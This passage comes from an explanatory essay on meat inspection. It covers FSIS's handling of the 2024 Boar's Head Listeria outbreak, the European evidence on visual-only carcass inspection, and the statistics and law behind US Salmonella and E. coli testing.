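In September 2022 FSIS sent officers to carry out a food safety assessment, an in-depth review of the whole plant. They found rust, condensation, leaking pipes, holes in the walls and floors, beetles in a hallway, and meat residue on equipment that company staff had already checked and released for use. The officers warned that such findings could affect product safety if the plant did not deal with them properly. Their assessment ended with "No follow up visit is necessary," according to the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, who quotes it in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch"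 since 2022?*

The problems continued. In July 2024, when investigators already suspected the plant of causing an outbreak, FSIS (2024) went through its inspection records for the previous six months. Inspectors had carried out 1,048 tasks and written 35 noncompliance records, which are official notes that a plant has broken a rule. They had found:

- meat residue on equipment and other surfaces before work began, on nine dates between February and July
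- black mould on steel vats, and green algae in standing water
- flies going in and out of vats of pickling solution
- water dripping from a ceiling that someone had already patched
- blood leaking onto the floor of a cooler that smelled rancid.

Inspectors found all of this by sight and smell. The plant had to restore sanitary conditions after each record, but FSIS took no enforcement action in those six months. Notes from weekly meetings described poor conditions in the coolers and the company's plans to hire more cleaners.

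FSIS had a system for identifying troubled plants, but it did not flag Jarratt. The system measured how often inspectors' checks of the rules most relevant to public health found a violation. From April to June 2024, Jarratt's rate was 1.47 percent, below the early-warning threshold of 2.49 percent. FSIS had also been testing the plant's finished products, and every result in the previous six months had been acceptable.

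### The outbreak

FSIS opened its investigation on 12 July 2024, after people in several states fell ill with the same strain of *Listeria monocytogenes*. On 25 July the Maryland health department confirmed the bacterium in an unopened package of the plant's liverwurst, and FSIS suspended inspection on the liverwurst line, which forced production there to stop.

The next day Boar's Head recalled about 207,000 pounds of meat. On 29 July genetic sequencing matched the Maryland sample to the outbreak, and FSIS suspended the rest of the plant. On 30 July the company expanded the recall to more than 7 million pounds.

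In the end 61 people in 19 states became infected. Sixty of them went to hospital and ten died. Half were 78 or older.

FSIS officers had taken 81 samples at the plant on 24 and 25 July, including 20 of product. The only one that tested positive for *Listeria* came from a pallet jack, a small lifting truck that staff moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. The bacteria were hard to detect even when officers tested for them in a contaminated plant.

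### What USDA's reviews found

In its *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), FSIS named inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor. It singled out residue on equipment, condensation and damage to the building, all of which inspectors had recorded. Residue feeds *Listeria* and helps it form biofilms, thin layers of bacteria that staff have to scrub off. Condensation had dripped onto exposed meat, and a fan had blown it directly onto products.

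FSIS also criticized its own use of inspectors' records. It said inspectors should consider whether repeated violations meant the whole system had failed, and that they needed better training and tools to do this. It introduced weekly checks for *Listeria* risks such as leaks, cracked floors and building work, and promised to revise its warning system. Its laboratories would also test for harmless relatives of the pathogen, because the dangerous species can live in the same places.

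The office of Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, judged the department more harshly, saying that USDA "took virtually no action" and should have closed the plant years earlier. CBS News reported that a possible "imminent threat" to food safety appeared in inspection records from at least two years before, and that USDA's Inspector General was looking into whether federal and state inspectors had responded properly. The public safety chapter of USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026, describes animal-fighting cases and does not mention Boar's Head.

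Henderson (2025) reports in *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* that FSIS took over inspection at Jarratt from the state and promised 90 days of closer monitoring once the plant reopened. The plant reopened in February 2026. In June, Marler asked FSIS whether it had referred the case to the Justice Department and whether law enforcement still had a hold on the records. He received 78 pages, many of them already public, and wrote in *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands* that they did not answer his questions.

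### What the case says about sensory inspection

Inspectors at Jarratt saw the conditions that FSIS later blamed, while laboratory tests missed the bacteria. FSIS tested one product sample a month there, which was its highest routine frequency. If 1 percent of the plant's packages had contained *Listeria*, twelve monthly samples would have had only an 11 percent chance of including a contaminated one (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>).

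But hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Mould and residue showed that *Listeria* could thrive at Jarratt, not that it was there. To judge how good a warning they gave, we would need to know how many of the roughly 2,600 ready-to-eat plants under FSIS had similar records and made nobody ill. Some certainly had bad records. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described insanitary conditions at other Boar's Head plants, which investigators did not link to the outbreak.

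The warning system was also poorly designed to pick up the problems inspectors recorded. It used the share of checks that failed, so a serious fault counted for less the more checks inspectors did. Residue on nine mornings counted as nine separate violations, each closed once someone had cleaned up, although together they suggested that the plant could not keep its equipment clean. An inspector on site could have recognised that pattern without new science, but acting on it required a supervisor willing to suspend a large plant before anyone had found a pathogen.

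FSIS had the power to close a plant for months. On 3 April 2026 it suspended inspection of fully cooked products at a JBS plant in Moberly, Missouri (Parker, 2026, *Long-closed JBS production line expected to reopen after listeria found in April*). The suspension lasted about four and a half months (Patton, 2026, *JBS Moberly plant back open, documents detail sanitation concerns*). But someone had found *Listeria* there, which made the decision much easier to defend than it would have been at Jarratt in the spring of 2024.

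Jarratt is therefore good evidence that sensory inspection can find dangerous conditions, and that this achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. It is not evidence for examining every carcass, because the inspectors were looking at floors, vats and ceilings. Feeling livers at a slaughterhouse would not have kept *Listeria* out of cooked liverwurst. Reformers had never proposed to stop sanitation checks, which were part of the 1996 rule.

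The case should also worry people who would leave safety to companies. Boar's Head was subject to the HACCP rule and swabbed its own surfaces for *Listeria*. When a swab suggested that some species of *Listeria* was present, staff cleaned the spot and tested it again without finding out whether it was the dangerous species. Staff had also passed dirty equipment as clean in 2022.

FSIS now plans to combine the two kinds of evidence. Inspectors at ready-to-eat plants will take four surface swabs whenever they collect a product sample, two from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that don't. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reported that the programme will start in January 2027 and reach all nine FSIS districts by the end of March. FSIS piloted it in three districts but had not published the results by October 2026.

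## Does handling and cutting carcasses do more harm than good?

In October 1993 the World Congress on Meat and Poultry Inspection, an association of government regulators from countries that trade meat, concluded that sensory inspection after slaughter had to change. GAO reported its three reasons:

- Inspection wastes resources and cannot detect pathogens.
- Many countries have eradicated the animal diseases it was designed to find.
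- Hands-on methods "virtually ensure" that inspectors spread contamination from one carcass to another.

The most serious of these charges is that inspectors spread contamination. If they carry *Salmonella* from carcass to carcass as well as missing it, the government may be doing more than wasting money, because people might be safer if nobody felt or cut the meat. GAO gave no measurements to support the charge, but researchers had already made some and have made more since.

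### How an inspector can spread bacteria

An inspector examines one carcass after another with the same hands and knife. A lymph node that looks normal can contain *Salmonella*, and a knife that slices it open can carry the bacteria into the next cut. Pigs' heads are a particular problem because the mouth, tonsils and lymph nodes often harbour *Salmonella* and *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a gut bacterium that gives people diarrhoea and fever.

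The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, reviewed the evidence in a series of opinions on different animals. Its opinion on cattle, *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection* (2013), describes an experiment at Bristol University. Researchers put two strains of bacteria, identifiable by their antibiotic resistance, on the organs of one slaughtered animal. An inspector examined these organs in the usual way, then those of other cattle.

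When the inspector did not clean anything between animals, the marker bacteria turned up on the organs of several animals in a row. When the inspector washed with soap and dipped the knife in water at 81°C, they still turned up on some. Some bacteria remained on the hands after washing, and the hot water does not reach the knife's handle. The researchers got the same result with sheep. The experiment shows that the official hygiene routine does not fully prevent inspectors from spreading bacteria, but not how much inspectors spread in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the contamination themselves.

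Two other studies used natural contamination. In one from 1980, researchers found *Salmonella* in 32 percent of cattle livers when workers removed the organs and in 82 percent after inspection. Inspectors feel the liver and cut into it, so inspection is a likely cause, but the comparison can't rule out other contact at the same stage. In a 2012 study, cutting into cattle lymph nodes spread *Salmonella* to the surrounding tissue and to the mince made from it.

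A survey of two large Australian pig slaughterhouses found *Salmonella* on 14 percent of inspectors' hands during routine work and *E. coli* in half the samples (Pointon, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learned and Outcomes from Risk-Based Modernisation of Post-Mortem Inspection and Disposition*). Plant workers touch the meat too, and a Portuguese survey found *Salmonella* on 9.3 percent of meat handlers. Pointon and colleagues concluded that inspection generally adds few bacteria to a carcass but may substantially increase the number of contaminated carcasses.

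The most direct test compared 800 finished pig carcasses after traditional inspection with 800 after visual-only inspection, in which the inspector looks but does not routinely touch or cut. Researchers found *Salmonella* or *Yersinia* on five carcasses (0.63 percent) in the first group and two (0.25 percent) in the second. If the method made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 45 percent of the time. A trial would need roughly 4,900 carcasses under each method to reliably detect a real difference of this size. EFSA suggested that the effect might be clearer in plants with more contamination, since some studies have found one or other of these bacteria on more than 40 percent of pig carcasses. At the time, nobody had tested this suggestion.

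### What the hands and knife find in pigs

Even a little added contamination matters if handling finds nothing important. In New Zealand in the late 1980s, S. C. Hathaway and A. I. McKenzie evaluated sheep inspection and helped develop a way to assess each procedure by its effect on risk. EFSA cites their work to support its view that most abnormalities inspectors find concern animal health or meat quality and pose no serious threat to people. Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry body, lists a 1991 paper by the pair among the early challenges to the scientific validity of traditional inspection.

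Danish records show what inspectors find in pigs. In 2005 they examined 20.6 million animals. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection* (2011), the first in the series, lists the results, including these:

| Finding | Pigs affected | Pigs condemned for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic pleurisy (old inflammation of the chest lining) | 28.38% | 0.01% |
| Abscesses | 5.31% | 0.19% |
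| Infected tail bites | 1.39% | 0.14% |
| Chronic pneumonia | 0.65% | 0.01% |

Inspectors recorded pleurisy in about 5.8 million pigs and condemned about 2,000 for it. The bacteria behind these conditions mostly make pigs ill or infect people who handle them, and seldom cause illness through food. *Staphylococcus aureus*, which is common in abscesses, can cause food poisoning, but only after it has multiplied in the food and produced a toxin. The strains responsible usually come from people.

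EFSA judged that pork inspection clearly reduced the risk from only one agent, the *Trichinella* worm, which inspectors find by testing muscle in a laboratory. It judged that inspection somewhat reduced the risk from pork tapeworm but not from *Salmonella* or *Yersinia*.

Researchers then had to find out how much inspectors would miss if they stopped touching the carcass. In Denmark, Mousing's *Meat safety consequences of implementing visual postmortem meat inspection procedures* (1997) compared the two methods in more than 180,000 pigs, covering 58 types of lesion. EFSA cites it as evidence that leaving out the cuts does not make visual examination less accurate. This applies only to what inspectors can see without cutting, which excludes an abscess deep inside a lung. EFSA expected visual-only inspection to miss somewhat more disease overall, with little difference for typical cases that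 affect several organs.

Australian researchers Pointon, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *Risk assessment of organoleptic postmortem inspection procedures for pigs*, studied 36,059 pigs at three slaughterhouses over a year and measured bacterial hazards in both normal and abnormal tissue. The 2024 review by Pointon and colleagues estimated that without handling, inspectors would miss an extra abnormality in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 carcasses. Australia produces 5.6 million pigs a year, so at those rates inspectors would miss 560 to 5,600 more abnormalities a year, most of them blemishes that pose no danger to people who eat the meat.

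The review also reports that inspectors potentially contaminate 214 carcasses for every abscess containing *Salmonella* that they find by cutting the lymph nodes of pigs' heads.

The ratio is good evidence that this cut rarely finds *Salmonella*, but weak evidence of how much harm the cut does. "Potentially" covers every carcass the inspector handles afterwards under the model's assumptions, and an abscess may hold far more bacteria than a knife leaves behind. The researchers did not estimate how many people would fall ill with or without the cut. Australia's meat industry also initiated the review, and some of its authors worked for industry organisations.

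EFSA nevertheless concluded that the risk from spreading bacteria was greater than the risk from the conditions that inspectors would miss. In 2013 it acknowledged that the experimental data were relatively limited and called for research on how much handling contributes to contamination. Sava Buncic, who had been a member of EFSA's working group on pigs, wrote with Alban and Blagojevic in *Meat inspection and interventions to control biological hazards in pig abattoirs* (2019) that studies measuring this in pigs were still lacking, but that basic food hygiene principles made it reasonable to assume that handling contributes to contamination.

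The case against handling and cutting pig carcasses therefore depends more on how little inspectors find by doing so than on the harm it causes. If a cut has almost no benefit for people who eat the pork, even a small risk of spreading *Salmonella* is enough reason not to make that cut.

### Europe's change of method

According to *A risk and benefit assessment for visual-only meat inspection* (Hill, Brouwer and colleagues, 2013), European rules from 2004 already allowed visual-only inspection of pigs, but only those kept in controlled housing since weaning. Denmark was keen to use visual-only inspection, and its parliament decided in 2007 to modernise meat inspection. The Danish Veterinary and Food Administration worked with the University of Copenhagen and the Danish Meat Association to find ways to do this without endangering human health.

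Denmark also exported pork, so it needed other governments to agree. It asked the United States to accept visual inspection of lungs, livers and their lymph nodes as equivalent to feeling and cutting them (FSIS, 2021). The request covered market pigs about six months old and excluded sows and boars. FSIS experts met Danish officials in December 2008 to review the system.

EFSA recommended in 2011 that inspectors stop routinely feeling and cutting pig carcasses. The European Union (2014) then amended its rules to make visual-only inspection the standard method for pigs of every age and from every type of farm, citing EFSA's finding about cross-contamination as a reason.

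Inspectors can still feel and cut the carcass of a suspect pig. They may suspect an animal because of information from the farm, signs of illness before slaughter or a visible problem with the carcass. EFSA wanted them to examine such pigs away from the slaughter line, so that cutting one carcass would not contaminate the next, and to use laboratory tests where necessary. Some countries that import European pork also still require inspectors to examine carcasses by hand.

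EFSA attached the condition that inspectors who rely only on sight must have enough light, time and space to see properly. This may limit line speeds, because an inspector who looks at a carcass too quickly cannot then find by touch what he or she missed.

The European reform of pig inspection changed what the official did with each carcass but did not hand the decision to the company. *Causes of Condemnations of Edible Parts of Slaughtered Pigs in Bavaria* covers 307,866 pigs that passed through one German plant in 2021 and 2022. An official veterinary inspector was responsible for checks throughout the process, starting with the documents that arrived with the animals.

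American proposals often combined these two changes. Under the streamlined cattle system that FSIS tested around 1990, inspectors stopped feeling several organs and company employees took over the trimming. Someone can accept all the evidence that dirty hands and knives contaminate carcasses and still want a government inspector to look at every animal.

Europe gave companies the main responsibility for safe meat. EFSA thought their quality systems could remove many harmless blemishes, but left regulators to decide who should do this. Pointon and colleagues report that experienced slaughter-line workers in Australia detected 90 percent of the pigs that had pleurisy while removing the organs. This suggests that company staff can recognise an obvious condition, but it doesn't show what they would do if reporting a problem cost their employer money.

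The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) warned in its *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection* (2012) that traditional poultry inspection may not fully deal with the most important biological hazards. EFSA's experts disagreed about whether inspectors should stop feeling and cutting cattle carcasses.

### Tuberculosis in cattle

In a 2013 opinion, EFSA's panel on biological hazards recommended visual-only inspection for healthy-looking cattle, for the same reason as for pigs. In the same opinion, EFSA's animal health experts recommended that inspectors keep feeling the lungs and cutting the lymph nodes of the airways to find bovine tuberculosis.

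The panels' conclusions conflict because the panels had different aims. In Europe, people catch bovine tuberculosis from raw milk or from contact with infected animals, and EFSA found no evidence that they catch it from meat. Cutting lymph nodes to find it therefore does little to protect people who eat the meat. But officials can trace a lesion found at slaughter back to an infected farm, and so protect other herds, farm workers and people who drink raw milk.

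Each year from 1993 to 2001, slaughterhouse inspection in Ireland detected between 27 and 46 percent of the herds newly infected with bovine tuberculosis. These herds had passed their annual skin test. In 2010, the share was 15.2 percent in England and 6.6 percent in Wales. Countries officially free of the disease may do little or no routine testing on farms, so they depend even more on slaughterhouse inspection. After inspectors in Germany found lesions in one animal in 2008, 101 of the 173 cattle in its herd tested positive on skin tests, and investigators traced the infection to 11 more farms.

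Inspectors may have to examine many carcasses to find one case of bovine tuberculosis. Australia set up a programme in 1992 for inspectors to send suspicious lumps to a laboratory. By 1999 the country had slaughtered almost 70 million cattle and inspectors had submitted 22,022 lumps, but bovine tuberculosis had caused only 72 of them. Yet the programme found three-quarters of all new cases in those years. The United States started a similar programme in 2000 and pays inspectors and slaughterhouses that submit positive samples.

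Estimates of the sensitivity of routine inspection vary widely. In an Australian study, it found 47 percent of the cases that detailed dissection found, and in two Ethiopian studies it found 55 and 29 percent. An analysis that combined many studies estimated its sensitivity at 71 percent, with a range of 38 to 92 percent, compared with 96 percent for detailed dissection.

EFSA had no field data on how well inspectors would find tuberculosis in cattle by sight alone. It commissioned a model based on published research and expert opinion, with France as the example. The model estimated the share of *all* affected animals that slaughterhouse inspection would detect, including those with no visible signs, so its figures are much lower than the sensitivities above:

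| Condition in cattle | Current inspection | Visual-only inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Bovine tuberculosis and similar lumps | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Tapeworm cysts | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Liver fluke | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| Respiratory disease | 23% | 19% |
| Foot and leg disorders | 15% | 15% |
| Bruising and injury | 60% | 60% |
| Broken limbs | 99% | 99% |

The fall in the detection rate for tuberculosis is large enough to delay the discovery of an outbreak. Suppose that 20 cattle are infected and that inspectors have the same independent chance of detecting each one. With current inspection, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.948<sup>20</sup>, or 66 percent. With visual-only inspection, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the experts' estimates, but the modelled fall is consistent with the biology, since an inspector who does not cut a lymph node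 cannot see a small lesion inside it.

Sheep and goats present the same problem. EFSA found that slaughterhouse inspection was in practice the only surveillance for tuberculosis in these animals, and that inspectors would detect fewer cases if they stopped handling and cutting carcasses.

### Tapeworm cysts

The beef tapeworm is a better test of whether cutting protects the person eating the meat, because people do catch it from raw or undercooked beef. Inspectors cut into the cheek muscles and heart to look for cysts, but in infected cattle the cheek muscles hold only about 6.5 percent of the cysts and the heart about 15.7 percent. Living cysts are harder to notice than dead ones because they are translucent and blend into the muscle.

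Routine inspection misses many infected animals. Studies that compared it with detailed dissection found that inspectors detected between 17 and 71 percent of them. Inspectors detect up to 78 percent of heavy infections but 27 percent of light ones, which are more common. In Belgium, a blood test found signs of infection in 3.09 percent of 1,164 cattle, while the rate found by routine inspection was 0.26 percent. But additional cuts into the heart raised detection about two and a half times in one study.

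A 1997 New Zealand risk assessment estimated that if inspectors stopped cutting for cysts, human infections would rise from between 0.5 and 1.1 a year to between 0.6 and 1.3. That is an increase of about a fifth, or one extra case nationwide every five to ten years. The infection is usually mild or causes no symptoms. The result can't be applied directly to countries where cysts are more common or where people often eat raw beef.

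Australia's 2023 standard requires inspectors to cut the cheek muscles only of cattle that may have grazed where there were tapeworm eggs, for example on land contaminated with human sewage. Inspectors still cut every heart, mainly to look for a different parasite. Australia could relax its rules more easily than some European countries because it had been free of bovine tuberculosis since 1997, and a survey of 493,316 cattle in 2008 found no tapeworm cysts.

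### Animal health and welfare

Visual-only inspection makes little difference to animal welfare checks. Officials can see most signs of poor welfare, such as lameness, injuries and thin bodies, while the animal is alive. In the cattle model, switching to visual-only inspection did not meaningfully change detection of any welfare condition considered. It also made almost no difference to detection of foot-and-mouth disease, which causes visible blisters.

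Slaughterhouses are also useful places to watch for new outbreaks because so many animals pass through them. EFSA noted that inspectors had been the first to detect several outbreaks of epidemic disease in European pigs. Inspection can also help farmers by revealing unnoticed infections with liver fluke, which makes cattle grow more slowly and produce less milk. Inspectors would miss more of the mild cases if they did not cut the liver.

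But farmers benefit from what inspectors find only if somebody tells them about it. EFSA found that the authorities made little use of the information inspectors collected about pigs, and that cattle farmers received little feedback about liver fluke. Better reporting might therefore do more for animal health than some of the cuts inspectors make, without spreading bacteria.

### Cameras

Visual-only inspection also makes it more plausible that cameras could do part of the work. Buncic and colleagues described research on imaging systems that detect abnormalities and contamination on carcasses and organs and distinguish between types of each.

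A camera would have some advantages over a person, because it does not get tired or cold. According to EFSA, inspectors miss rare abnormalities more often than common ones, and poor light, noise, draughts and fast lines make it harder for them to concentrate. Rare abnormalities may still be difficult for a camera to detect, because developers have fewer examples for training the software.

An ordinary camera, like an inspector who only looks, cannot detect *Salmonella* on clean skin, an abscess deep in a lung or a small tuberculous lesion inside an uncut lymph node. False alarms are also a problem. If a plant slaughters 10,000 healthy pigs a day and its camera wrongly flags 5 percent, inspectors must examine 500 carcasses by hand. Unless they do this away from the line, they will cause some of the contamination that visual-only inspection was meant to prevent.

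## Can laboratory testing do what the senses cannot?

A laboratory can find *Salmonella* on a chicken that looks clean. But the bacteria must first multiply until there are enough to detect, which usually takes a day or more, and the slaughter line keeps moving during that time.

### What a test finds

To test a chicken, a technician rinses the whole bird after chilling and tests the liquid. Beef carcasses are too big to rinse, so under the 1996 rule FSIS told plants to let each one cool for at least 12 hours and then rub a sponge over three patches of 100 square centimetres each, on the flank, brisket and rump.

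Some tests show only whether a sample contains a particular bacterium. Others count colony-forming units (CFU), cells or clumps of cells that can grow into a visible colony. A count is more informative because a larger dose is more likely to make someone ill. FSIS laboratories began counting *Salmonella* in raw poultry rinses only in August 2022, according to FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*.

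A negative result applies only to the sample tested. In the survey that found *E. coli* O157:H7 on 0.2 percent of steers and heifers, staff tested only 60 square centimetres of tissue from each carcass. They would have missed bacteria anywhere else, so the true share was probably higher.

Testing every carcass would be impractical. A plant that kills 65,000 chickens a day would use 26,000 litres of rinse, at 400 millilitres per bird, and would have to keep every bird in cold storage until its result came back. Plants and inspectors therefore test samples, and what they can learn depends on how many they take.

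### How many samples are enough?

If a share *p* of carcasses is contaminated, a carcass picked at random has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean. The chance that *n* carcasses picked independently are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Otherwise the sample includes at least one contaminated carcass, so

chance of at least one positive = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95 percent chance of at least one positive, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> must be no more than 0.05. The smallest such *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. When *p* is small, this is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

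| Share contaminated | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a positive | Chance that 60 samples include a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

Testing a few dozen samples will almost certainly detect *Salmonella* in a plant where a quarter of the chickens carry it, but will usually miss *E. coli* O157:H7 on beef if it is as rare as the survey suggested.

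These figures assume a perfect test and random samples. If a test detects only 80 percent of contaminated samples, a plant with 1 percent contamination needs 373 samples instead of 299. Contaminated carcasses also tend to occur in runs, because they come from the same farm or pass through the same faulty machine, so samples taken close together provide less information than the same number spread over a week.

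### Clearing a product and checking a process

If a plant tests 299 chickens from a day's production of 65,000 and finds no *Salmonella*, it can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the birds are contaminated. But 1 percent of 65,000 is 650, so the batch could still contain hundreds of contaminated chickens. To learn even this much before selling the birds, the plant would have to hold the whole day's production until the results came back.

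Testing is better at verifying a process than at clearing a product. A plant needs far fewer samples to find out whether its process has got worse, and it can collect them over several weeks. If it usually finds *Salmonella* on about 5 birds in 50 and then finds it on 15 in 50, something has probably changed, either in the plant or on the farms that supply it. A result that takes two days is still useful, because the plant will be running the same machines next week.

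### Company testing before 1996

FSIS did not routinely test for bacteria or require plants to do so in 1993 and early 1994, when GAO asked 157 plants what testing they did. GAO chose the plants to cover a range of regions, sizes and types of work, so their answers may not represent the whole industry.

Of the 157 plants, 76 tested for bacteria. Among plants that produced more than a million pounds a year, 61 of 97 tested, compared with 15 of the 60 smaller ones. Plants that did not test mostly blamed the cost, and testing programmes cost from $600 to $750,000 a year. Only 3 of the 14 plants that only slaughtered animals had a programme, although most gut bacteria reach the meat during slaughter.

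The plants seem to have learned from testing, since 74 of the 76 that tested made changes. Sixty-four improved their cleaning, 30 altered equipment or the building, and 44 changed how they managed production or suppliers. Some cut holes in machines so that staff could clean inside them. Others dropped suppliers whose meat kept arriving with high counts.

But the programmes had little in common. Some plants swabbed equipment once a week for bacteria of any kind, while others tested equipment and products daily for specific pathogens. Limits for clean equipment ranged from zero to more than 100,000 colonies per square inch, and limits for *Staphylococcus* on raw meat ranged from zero to 600 colonies per gram. A plant could do well on its own tests by choosing a lenient limit.

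FSIS had a guideline of 100 colonies per square inch for equipment but generally gave it only to plants that wanted to replace a mid-shift clean with testing. It also did not tell plants what others had discovered. Four plants each found through laborious testing that they could not properly clean one type of conveyor belt. Other plants were still using it and had not heard about the problem.

Officials at 48 of the 76 plants wanted FSIS to provide guidelines for judging test results. Plant officials disagreed over whether testing should be compulsory. Those at 53 of the plants that already tested said it should be, while those at 54 of the 81 plants that did not test said it should stay voluntary.

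### Company tests for *E. coli*

Under the 1996 rule, companies test for generic *E. coli*. FSIS had first proposed testing for *Salmonella*, but a panel of experts at a conference in Philadelphia in May 1995 recommended *E. coli* because it is more common and easier for laboratories to count. More than 99 percent of the broilers in FSIS's national survey had detectable *E. coli*, so almost every test gives the plant a count it can compare with earlier ones.

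The number of tests depends on how many animals a plant kills:

| Animal | Carcasses per test | "Marginal" result | "Unacceptable" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 300 | any *E. coli* detected | above 100 CFU per cm² |
| Pigs | 1,000 | above 10 CFU per cm² | above 10,000 CFU per cm² |
| Chickens | 22,000 | above 100 CFU per ml | above 1,000 CFU per ml |

FSIS used its national surveys to set the marginal limit at the level that about 80 percent of carcasses fell below, and the unacceptable limit at the level that about 98 percent fell below. It then rounded both to powers of ten. A plant misses the target if a single result is unacceptable, or if more than 3 of its latest 13 results are above the marginal limit. Each new result replaces the oldest of the 13, which is called a moving window.

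A plant that kills 65,000 chickens a day takes about three samples a day, so it needs four or five days to fill a window. Very small plants can take as few as 13 samples a year, all between June and August, when food poisoning is most common.

FSIS chose the limit of 3 in 13 so that a plant performing at the national level would meet it about 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure leaves out the separate rule about unacceptable results. If 18 percent of a plant's results are marginal and 2 percent are unacceptable, the plant has about a 61 percent chance of meeting both rules in a given window.

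A missed target is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong. FSIS recognised that no single set of results could show for certain whether a plant had a problem, and called the limits "criteria" rather than "standards". A plant that misses them is inspected more closely but not automatically punished. When FSIS applied the criteria to its survey data, 11 of 31 pig plants missed them at least a fifth of the time. FSIS took this as a sign that many plants should adjust their processes, but an average plant could miss them that often by chance.

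The test also suits some animals better than others. Most steers and heifers in the survey had no detectable *E. coli*, and FSIS acknowledged that this could raise questions about the test's usefulness for cattle. For chickens, a rising count may show that a plant is tearing more intestines, but it cannot show that a flock arrived heavily infected with *Salmonella*, because healthy chickens also carry *E. coli*.

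### Government tests for *Salmonella*

FSIS did not use its own *Salmonella* tests to decide whether a particular batch could be sold, so a chicken that tested positive remained legal. It used them to compare each plant with the national average. For broilers, this set the limit at 20 percent, and a plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 samples were positive. Twelve is slightly more than 20 percent of 51 because FSIS allowed for bad luck. If a share *p* of a plant's chickens carries *Salmonella*, its chance of passing is the sum of its chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12 positives:

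chance of passing = Σ C(51, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>51−*k*</sup>, for *k* = 0 to 12

C(51, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of 51. A plant exactly at the limit has a 79 percent chance of passing, in line with FSIS's aim of 80 percent. The chance would be 69 percent with 11 positives allowed and 87 percent with 13.

In 2016 FSIS announced a stricter standard for broilers. FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products* allows 5 positives in 51 samples, or 9.8 percent, over 52 weeks. The same calculation works for both standards:

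| True share of birds with *Salmonella* | Chance of passing, 12 of 51 | Chance of passing, 5 of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 15% | 96% | 20% |
| 20% | 79% | 4% |
| 25% | 48% | under 1% |
| 30% | 20% | under 1% |
| 40% | 1% | under 1% |

The 1996 test could reliably identify plants far above the 20 percent limit for *Salmonella*, but not plants slightly above it. A plant with *Salmonella* on a quarter of its birds would pass almost half the time. Repeating the test helps a lot. A plant at 30 percent has only a 4 percent chance of passing twice in a row, and a plant exactly at the limit has less than a 1 percent chance of failing three times in a row.

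Neither standard accounts for how many *Salmonella* cells a bird carries or how dangerous the strain is. A plant could cut the number of cells on every bird by 90% and score no better if the laboratory still found a few on each.

### What the law lets a positive result do

A test result protects people only if somebody has to act on it. For raw meat, that obligation has depended largely on whether the law considers a product adulterated when it contains the bacterium detected.

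The American Public Health Association sued the Secretary of Agriculture, Earl Butz, arguing that the wording of the official inspection stamp was misleading on raw meat and poultry that might contain *Salmonella*. It wanted labels to carry a warning and cooking instructions. In *American Public Health Association v. Butz* (1974), a federal appeals court ruled against the association, saying that *Salmonella* did not make raw meat adulterated and that Congress had not meant the stamp to promise that meat was free of it. The court reasoned that "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid" and know how to prepare meat safely.

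The ruling relied on ordinary cooking to make the meat safe. That argument was weaker for hamburgers, which many Americans ate pink in the middle. In September 1994, after the Jack in the Box outbreak, Michael Taylor announced that FSIS would treat raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 as adulterated and would begin testing for it. Food industry groups sued, but a federal court in Texas refused to stop the programme. It accepted that ground beef containing the bacterium could make people ill even when many Americans would consider it properly cooked.

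In its 1996 rule, FSIS explained why it treated *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Salmonella* differently. A few cells of *E. coli* O157:H7 can be dangerous, so any amount makes the product adulterated. *Salmonella* ordinarily has to multiply to fairly large numbers before it causes illness, although people's vulnerability varies widely. The distinction is a reasonable generalisation, but a small dose of *Salmonella* can sometimes cause illness, especially in young children and old people.

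Even sparse testing can be worthwhile when the law restricts the sale of contaminated batches. Suppose a company takes 60 samples from each batch of beef and 0.2 percent of the meat is contaminated. It has an 11 percent chance of finding *E. coli* O157:H7 in any one batch, but a 91 percent chance of finding it at least once in 20 batches. If the company cannot legally sell an affected batch as raw ground beef, each positive costs it money, which gives it a reason to remove hides more carefully or change suppliers even though most of its tests come back negative.

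### Supreme Beef

Since *Salmonella* did not automatically make raw meat adulterated, FSIS needed another legal basis for its performance standards. Under the meat law, meat is also adulterated if a plant prepares, packs or holds it in insanitary conditions that may make it harmful. FSIS argued that a plant had to use available methods of controlling bacteria to keep conditions sanitary, so a plant that kept failing the *Salmonella* standard was breaking the law.

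Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef it bought from slaughterhouses, failed three sets of *Salmonella* tests. When FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, the company sued. It said its plant was clean and the bacteria were already in the meat when it arrived.

In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court sided with the company and ruled that FSIS could not close a grinding plant just for failing the standard. The court said the law was about conditions inside the plant, and a positive test on finished meat did not show that those conditions had caused the contamination.

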